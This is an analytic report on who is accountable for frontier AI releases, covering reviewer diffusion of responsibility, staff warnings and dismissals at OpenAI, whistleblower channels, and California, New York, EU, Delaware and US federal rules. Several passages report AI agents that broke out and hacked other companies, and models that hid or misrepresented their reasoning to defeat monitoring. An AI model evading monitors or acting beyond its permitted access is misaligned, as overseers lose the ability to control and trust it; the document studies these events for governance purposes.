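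These results don't carry over directly to a company's safety reviewers. The students were strangers with seconds to react and no assigned task, while reviewers have days or weeks and are paid to look for problems. An assigned task makes a large difference. For *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the owner had asked a neighbour to watch the radio, 19 of 20 neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with four of 20 when the owner had not.

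Reviewers may therefore behave more like the neighbours who had agreed to watch the radio if each has a definite part of the evidence to check. If the company asks five people to "review the launch", they are closer to the students with the intercom. Reviewers also face a pressure the students didn't, since an objection may delay a product and annoy their superiors. The experiments suggest that sharing a task can make people less careful, but they don't show how much less careful professionals would be.

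### When five reviewers are worse than one

A simple calculation shows how much the size of that effect matters. Suppose a careful reviewer misses a flaw 40% of the time. Five equally careful reviewers working independently will all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

Now suppose that each reviewer relies on the others, skims the report and catches the flaw only 20% of the time. All five then miss it 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer working alone. If each reviewer's chance of catching the flaw falls below about 17%, the five together are more likely to miss it than the one careful reviewer.

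This is a pessimistic case. If the reviewers' care fell only as much as helping did in the average bystander study, each would still catch the flaw about 44% of the time, and the chance that all five would miss it would be less than 6%. So adding reviewers is usually worthwhile, unless they treat one another's signatures as a reason not to look.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely when they all read the same report. If the tests fail to reveal three in ten dangerous flaws, five careful reviewers together will still miss about 31% of all dangerous flaws. Boisjoly's superiors and the managers at Marshall all looked at charts that left out the undamaged flights, so adding more people to the call might not have helped.

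Catching a flaw also doesn't help if the decision owner never hears about it. If warnings have to go through three managers, and each passes on four in five, only about half will arrive. A company that adds a layer of management between its testers and its chief executive can easily lose more warnings than it gains by hiring more testers.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before a major Google event. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that the company had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Leaders had already set the launch date. One person told the reporters "We basically failed at the process" and said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

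OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests thought they had been sufficient but said the company was rethinking how it conducted them. The staff therefore disagreed about how serious the problem was.

An evaluator who needs more time can carry on testing if the release waits for the results. But if the release date is already fixed, the evaluator has to persuade somebody to move it, usually with incomplete results. Thiokol's engineers were in the same position when NASA asked them to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

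That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model's persuasive ability as "medium", which its framework at the time allowed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The extra time might have changed the decision if the Journal's sources were right. Otherwise, OpenAI was hurried but reached a conclusion that its rules permitted.

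### Warnings that reached executives at OpenAI

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, staff at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until July. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that this activity was one of several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on.

Two OpenAI employees gave a much clearer warning months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According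 to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

Executives in this case received the warning and chose to keep to the schedule, whereas at NASA the warning never reached the top. They might reasonably say they couldn't have foreseen an attack on another company, but they could hardly claim not to know that monitoring was weak, because two people had told them in writing. The article doesn't name the executives, so outsiders still can't ask them what they thought the risk was.

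Staff findings sometimes change a decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own test results. Those results were measurements of a particular model, and they came after an incident had made the danger obvious. The two employees, by contrast, criticised the testing conditions before anything had gone wrong, and the staff who distrusted the April 2025 update could say only that it felt "off".

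These few cases suggest that warnings are more likely to change a decision when they include numbers. Favoring such warnings is a reasonable way to filter out vague complaints but a bad way to learn about new dangers, since somebody has to suspect a danger before anyone can build a test for it. It also disadvantages people who complain that the tests are inadequate, because they lack the better tests that could supply the numbers.

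### Fears about unreleased models

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether tests and safeguards could make the next models safe enough to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had struggled to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

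Models may also be learning to defeat the checks. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Mills reports that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading version of it. If a model can mislead the monitoring system, every reviewer who relies on that system will miss the same flaw.

Staff with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to its delay in training a new model.

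The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss these fears as the views of a few discontented people. But the sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't establish how many of their colleagues agree. It also doesn't describe a case in which a named executive overruled an objection. Six days later, Amodei disclosed a hold on general releases. Staff warnings may have contributed to it, although he gave a different reason.

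One option under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Nobody would have to approve a public release either, which is when most of the companies' rules require someone to look at the evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) partly deals with this. When Anthropic puts certain high-risk models to internal use between its regular Risk Reports, the next report must explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, though staff may have been using the model for months by then.

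Employees can also warn their companies together. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Signing with hundreds of others is safer than objecting alone, and executives can see that the concern is widespread. But when a letter is about the general pace of development, a decision owner can't tell from it which model to hold back, or why.

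### The official channels

OpenAI and Anthropic have formal procedures for staff to escalate concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers almost any harm a model might do, while Anthropic's published procedure covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm | Possible breaches of the RSP |
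| Who receives the report | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another executive |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens next | Compliance reviews the concern with experts, but not as a formal investigation | The company promptly investigates |
| What the board learns | Compliance may refer the concern to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Quarterly updates on reports, and prompt notice of a proven breach with a material safety risk |
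| Does a report delay a release? | No provision for this | No provision for this |

OpenAI treats misconduct differently from safety concerns. An allegation that someone broke the law or company policy goes to an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews people. A safety concern leads to a check on whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. Compliance can therefore close the concern once it concludes that the appropriate people have considered it, even if the employee still thinks those people are wrong.

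This is a sensible way to keep a warning from being lost on its way up. At NASA, it might have alerted Moore to the engineers' objections. It would have helped the two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring less, because top executives had already read their warning and rejected it. Compliance could still have referred the matter to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC, but staff have no stated right to insist on a referral.

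The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees at AI companies, discussed an earlier version of the Raising Concerns Policy with OpenAI. AIWI judged the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier developer (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no way for employees to appeal the outcome, and no clear evidence that the Compliance team is independent of executives. It also doubted whether employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate, beyond the protection whistleblower law already gives them.

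AIWI warns staff that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because most people probably report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

At Anthropic, the board hears about reported breaches even if the company finds no substance in them, so executives can't keep a series of complaints from the directors by dismissing each one. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. But an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous, yet agrees that the executives followed the RSP in approving it, has no breach to report. Commenting on an earlier version of the policy, AIWI noted that Anthropic handled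 other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not published.

Such an employee has a better opportunity when Anthropic drafts a Risk Report, because the company sends staff criticism with the report to the executives who approve it and then to the board. A written objection therefore reaches the senior decision-makers, as Boisjoly's did not. At least 200 employees see the full report and can check whether the executives have answered the criticism. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared the full report with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some of the material had become too sensitive, which is understandable but means fewer people can object.

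### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff will use these channels only if they think it is safe. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published their letter to the SSC, SAG and another advisory body. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

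The company and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details.

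Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

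Wang's case is different because it concerns an executive's email account. Korbak and colleagues write that she had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access. They say the department failed to do so, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this to the executive within minutes. The three also deny giving journalists information about OpenAI's models, and say the company never asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

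Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential information or invading someone's privacy. A company that gives outside evaluators close access to its models also has good reason to control what its staff send them. The researchers know what they did but may not know everything the investigation found. All three researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI had applied loosely to other people, in which case both sides would be partly right.

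OpenAI's policy against retaliation protects good-faith reports to government bodies such as regulators, Congress and the California attorney general, but METR is not a government body. An employee who speaks to an evaluator as part of their job therefore depends on the ordinary rules for confidential information. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing the rules for this investigation while it was under way, and they asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

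Clearer rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Their former colleagues have heard that the company dismissed people who worked closely with an outside evaluator, but not exactly what those people did wrong. A careful employee might therefore tell METR less than the company would allow. The SSC could examine the evidence in private and tell staff whether the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, which would be more convincing than an assurance from the managers who made the decision.

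## Do laws and governments make a particular person answerable?

Laws on frontier AI do little to identify who is responsible for a release. Those in California, New York and the European Union place duties on the company, although the EU's code of practice also calls for companies to divide the work among particular positions. Delaware's general rules for company directors can make individual directors personally liable, but rarely do. Since June 2026, the US government has also taken part in some release decisions, so officials may share responsibility for them.

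| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What the company must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The company | A safety framework, and a risk summary for each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The company | Much the same, plus a filing with its owners and three contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
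| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The company, with duties for posts under the code | A report to the regulator, including how the company decided to go ahead | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | In force | Individual directors and officers | Nothing to the public | Damages, which go to the company |

### California makes companies keep their own promises

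According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance it uses to make sure staff follow the rules. It doesn't have to identify who makes the deployment decision. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that lists the languages the model supports and summarises the risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. The report doesn't have to identify who approved the release.

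If a company fails to publish these documents, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework, only the state attorney general can sue it, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company of the size these rules cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue.

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. If a company's framework required a particular executive to approve every dangerous model, the company would break the law by releasing one without that approval. A framework that left the decision to "the appropriate governance function", as Google DeepMind's does, would be much harder to break. A company can also change a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

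The law may also not cover some of the most important models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counted operations as the statute does, including those used in later fine-tuning, California doesn't require transparency reports for those models.

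According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators softened the bill in several ways, including by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and letting companies send their risk assessments of internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. Anthropic and a large coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill. Its supporters could fairly say that the law was meant to inform the public, not to assign blame. It also makes sense to fine a company, because it has the money and the state doesn't have to work out who did what. But Thompson objects that if only the organisation is held responsible, the people who made the decision may lose nothing.

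### What California's whistleblower rules add

SB 53's whistleblower rules do more to establish what particular people knew. A large developer must let its safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and give them monthly updates on what it is doing about each report. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. A director who has received a report could not easily claim to have been unaware of the danger it described, whereas Jesse Moore, who gave the final approval for the Challenger launch, could truthfully say that nobody had told him about the engineers' objections.

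The rules also help dismissed staff who sue. An employee has to show only that whistleblowing probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

But the protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The disclosure must also concern a breach of the act or a specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The OpenAI staff who thought HH felt off in April 2025 would probably have met neither condition and would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

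SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate. METR, the outside evaluator that Tomek Korbak dealt with at OpenAI, is not among them. If OpenAI is right that the three researchers' dismissals concerned the handling of sensitive information, those dismissals fall largely outside the new protection.

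Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state keeps individual reports confidential. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without company names, so the public won't learn from it which company had an incident or who was responsible.

### New York drops its duty to designate someone

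New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came closer to identifying individuals. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it would have made large developers designate senior compliance staff and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have banned them from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 dropped these provisions and a section on whistleblowers, and brought the law close to California's.

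Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable criticism of the ban, since experts disagree about how much risk is unreasonable. But the ban would have let a court ask whether a company should have released a model. Under the amended act, a court can ask whether the company published the right documents, told the truth, reported incidents on time and followed its own framework.

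Losing the compliance officers matters less, because they would have been responsible for following the act and might have had no say in any particular launch.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. Defendants can usually argue this anyway, and sometimes they are right. A developer might reasonably blame a hospital that ignored a security warning. But the act would not require the developer to say who inside the company had approved the model.

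The act does require a company to give the state's Department of Financial Services the names of three contacts, whose duty is to receive inquiries from officials. The department keeps their contact details private. The contacts could be junior lawyers who have never attended a launch review.

The department could still make the law more useful by using its authority to require companies to report or publish more information about safety. It already makes the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security at many financial companies sign a yearly statement about cybersecurity. A similar rule for AI developers could require each transparency report to name the person who accepted the residual risk.

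### The EU code assigns duties to posts

The EU's AI Act also penalises companies. Its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider that breaks them intentionally or negligently. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company just for refusing to supply information. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), so the EU can reverse a release within its own market.

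Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a commitment to define who is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The code suggests dividing the work four ways:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
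- Executives in charge of research or products, such as the head of research, own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or products.
- An auditor, such as the head of internal audit, reports to the board on whether the whole system is adequate.

This arrangement allocates forward-looking responsibility in more detail than any other in these laws. Each person has a definite job, like the neighbours in Moriarty's beach experiment who had agreed to watch the radio. It also separates the people who want to build a model from those who check it. Kaplan, whom Anthropic appointed as its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) while he was its chief science officer, could hold the second job under it but not the third.

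However, none of the four jobs is to approve a release. After a disaster, the head of research could say that the chief risk officer had raised no objection, and the chief risk officer could reply that research owned the risk. Under the code, the company also has to specify only posts, not names, and it can choose a different arrangement if that suits its structure.

The code's reporting rules come closer to identifying a decision owner. A company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model that describes "how the decision to proceed" was made. It can redact this report only where national security laws require it. It must also keep track of its key decisions in case the office asks about them. The public gets a summary at most. A company might write only that its leadership team approved the model, but the office can demand more information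 and fine a company that refuses. These powers make the office a forum in Bovens's sense.

The office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, but that the commissioner in charge did not name the developers. By October, the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the act applies in such cases.

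The regulator's main weakness may be its small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

### How compliance adds hands at OpenAI

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets California and EU requirements. The framework divides responsibility between two legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for following the code, and its own board oversees systemic risk in the EU.

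A decision about a dangerous model could therefore involve the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive or a designee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the main company's board and then a second board in Ireland. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the Irish directors object. If they can keep a model off the European market, they share responsibility for every model they let through; otherwise, they are only advisers. They probably also rely on the same staff and test results as everyone else.

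Multinational companies often work through local subsidiaries, which helps regulators by giving them a company in their jurisdiction to question and fine. There is no sign that OpenAI set up this structure to avoid blame. But someone trying to learn who approved a release now has to deal with two companies, each of which can say that the other's staff did the work.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also doesn't specify who approves a release. It says that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved" and refers readers to the appendix of the company's Preparedness Framework that gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee. But OpenAI has designated only the Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 requires it to obey. If someone else approved a model, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company had broken only a voluntary promise. The attorney general could answer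 that the reference makes the appendix part of the binding document, and a court might have to decide.

Responsibility for changing the framework is also spread widely. SAG, the holders of five senior posts and "executive leadership" can all propose changes. The legal department oversees the process, and the SSC and the Irish board receive important changes "for oversight". OpenAI calls this its "update and approval process" but doesn't say who approves changes.

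### When shareholders can sue directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts can hold directors personally liable for failing to oversee their company. Lawyers call lawsuits alleging this failure Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The judge in that case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

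Shareholders can succeed by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or that the directors had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough, because the directors must have acted in bad faith.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim of the first kind against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Managers had received repeated reports of listeria in the company's plants before an outbreak killed three people in 2015. A shareholder obtained the board's records, which contained no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no committee on the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The directors argued that the company had complied with government food regulations, but the court said this didn't show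 that the board oversaw safety. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

One could make the same argument about catastrophic risk at a company that makes only frontier models. But the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic would have a better defence than Blue Bell's directors had, because OpenAI has a safety committee that reviews models and Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to the board. These arrangements would probably defeat a claim of the first kind even if the directors seldom objected to anything.

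Shareholders would have to prove that the directors knew about a serious warning and ignored it. SB 53 may make this a little easier, since it requires companies to give directors employees' reports every quarter. It also makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework, and Delaware's courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for knowingly tolerating illegal conduct than for taking a business risk that turned out badly. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area. A head of safety who knowingly ignored a danger might therefore be liable too.

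Even a successful claim does little for the victims. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the company receives any damages, which insurers often pay. The Blue Bell case ended in a $60 million settlement, and no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Federal food law, however, allows a court to convict a responsible executive without proof that the executive knew about the contamination, and Blue Bell's former chief executive pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2023. The AI laws of California, New York and the EU contain nothing similar.

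### The government joins the decision

The US government used to learn about most new models when the public did. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which officials would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

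On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare's analysis, the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

The order gives officials a chance to examine a model and, presumably, to offer advice. The Anthropic case shows that they can also reverse a release. A company will find it hard to refuse a request from a government with that power, so the GPT-5.6 decision was probably less voluntary than it looks. OpenAI's executives could plead compulsion to some extent, but like Thompson's sea captain, they still chose how to respond. They could, for example, have asked for written reasons or postponed the whole release.

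Supporters of early access can point out that officials don't profit from a launch and know things the companies don't, including secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. Critics have a strong argument about secrecy. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without it, outsiders can't tell what level of danger justifies a withdrawal, or whether officials treat rival companies alike. Export controls are also a poor tool here, since Congress created them to regulate what foreigners can obtain, not to decide whether a product is safe.

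### Who owns a release that officials have reviewed?

Suppose a company gives government officials 30 days to test a new model. They raise no objection, so the company releases it, and criminals use it to shut down several hospitals. The chief executive says that government experts saw nothing wrong, while the officials say that the framework is voluntary and that the company made the decision. Both statements are true, and each gives the public a reason to blame the other party.

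The company is still responsible for this release, because the release needed its approval but did not need the officials' review. The officials' responsibility is narrower. They had access to the model and, in practice, the power to stop its release, so Congress could fairly ask what they tested and whether 30 days was enough. They also deserve some of the blame if they spotted the danger and kept quiet. If the company gave them misleading evidence, it deserves a larger share.

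Responsibility may extend to officials once they have forced a company to withdraw a model. If Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's agreement to bring its models back on 1 July, somebody at the department in effect approved their return. That official would share responsibility with Anthropic's executives, and would also be responsible for the effects of the withdrawal. Anthropic's customers lost the models for nearly three weeks, and some may have been using them to fix security flaws.

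Officials are harder to hold answerable for any of this. Congress can hold hearings and inspectors general can investigate, but US law generally bars people from suing the federal government for damages over its officials' policy judgements. A hospital that suffered an attack would therefore be more likely to sue the company. The company could cite the government's review as evidence that it had been careful, but the review would not usually be a complete defence.

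The EU may learn more about the US government's role than the American public does. The code of practice requires a company to disclose in its report on a model whether input from outsiders, including governments, informed its decision to go ahead. If OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in Europe under the code, its report should mention the request to limit the release, unless American national security law required OpenAI to remove that information.

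### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

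Auditors could help a great deal if they are free to ask who approved a release and to compare the answer with the company's records. That would give the public something like the independent check New York removed from the RAISE Act. But a safety team and an auditor are two more groups that can say somebody else made the decision. An auditor who certifies that a company followed its process has not judged whether the model was safe, though after a disaster an executive may be tempted to suggest that the auditor did. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no fine set by law.

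Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let officials block a dangerous model, although it wouldn't set binding federal safety standards for companies to meet.
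- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Some of the industry's leaders want rules of this sort. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, because a company that helps write a standard can later cite its compliance as an excuse. But it applies at least as much to the present system, in which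 companies and officials reach agreements that the public can't read.

Schiff's bill would do the most to change who is responsible for a release. An official would have to approve the release, and could no longer claim to have only reviewed the model. The company's executives would still be responsible for requesting the release and for the evidence they submitted. The public would also need to know which official signed the approval, because a decision by "the Commerce Department" can be as hard to trace to a person as one by "OpenAI Leadership".

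## Would naming one accountable person for each release solve the problem?

Naming one person would solve the problem of hidden decision-makers. After a harmful release, outsiders would know whom to question, and that person couldn't claim that someone else had decided. It would do much less about a responsibility void, in which everyone has a good excuse, unless the company also gave the named person more information and authority. Most serious proposals therefore add other requirements, such as written objections, independent checks and a tested way to withdraw the model.

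### A record written before the release

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write a record of each consequential decision before acting on it. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company can still stop or undo it. Staff later add what happened. An independent supervisor reads the whole record, while the public gets a summary that names the decision owner but not the people who objected.

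Here is a specimen for Heron 2, an invented model from an invented company called Larkfield.

| Entry | Full record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Sell Heron 2 to all business customers from 14 March | The same |
| Evidence | Ines Okafor, head of evaluations: Heron 2 can break into poorly protected networks. Staff finished 9 of 12 planned tests. | Withheld until September, because it describes methods of attack |
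| Challenge | Tom Reyes, security engineer, 10 March: the missing tests cover attacks lasting several days, so sell only to vetted customers. | One objection, overridden |
| Decision owner | Mara Lindqvist, chief executive, 12 March. Overrode the objection because monitoring would catch long attacks. | Mara Lindqvist, chief executive |
| Can Larkfield undo it? | Yes. In a drill on 3 March, staff cut off all access in 40 minutes. | Yes, tested on 3 March |
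| What happened | By 2 April, a customer had spent six days using Heron 2 to break into a supplier's network. Monitoring missed it. Vetted customers only from 3 April. | Misuse by a customer. Sales restricted on 3 April. |

Because of this record, Lindqvist can't say that nobody foresaw a long attack, and she has to defend her reason for overruling Reyes. If Larkfield had tested its monitoring against long attacks and found it reliable, her decision may have been reasonable even though it turned out badly. If nobody had tested it, she was only guessing that it would work when she accepted the risk. Okafor has a good defence because she disclosed that three tests were missing.

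Rosenbacke and colleagues say the proposal works only under several conditions. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch must challenge the decision before it is made. They compare this person to a worker on a Toyota production line, who can pull a cord to stop the whole factory and may not be punished for it. The decision owner must be senior enough for naming them to make a difference. Earlier decisions must also be recorded, since whoever left three tests unfinished at Larkfield made Lindqvist's choice harder. Finally, serious harm or signs that the process failed must lead to a public review with possible consequences.

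They also want companies to publish figures, including how many decisions changed after a challenge. That count is more informative than the number of launches a company stopped, which could be low because reviewers were timid or because engineers fixed problems early.

There is no direct evidence yet that such records make AI releases safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues support the idea with 50 older practices, from juries to flight recorders, which they describe as illustrations, not proof. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. But the case for trying such records doesn't need to be very strong, because a company could start keeping them next week without waiting for a law or telling rivals what its models can do.

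### Owners for risks, and people who check them

Ordinary risk management assigns responsibility long before a launch. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that each risk have an owner, a senior manager who must make sure the company controls it. A register lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the measurements that would show it growing, and a plan of action. A chief risk officer runs this process and challenges the owners, but owns no risks, to avoid checking their own decisions. A board committee oversees the executives.

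This covers a gap in the decision record, because a risk owner has a duty both during training and after launch. But Larkfield might have one owner for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, each of whom finds their own risk tolerable, while nobody judges whether to release the model as a whole. A company would need risk owners to supply evidence and one person to decide on the release.

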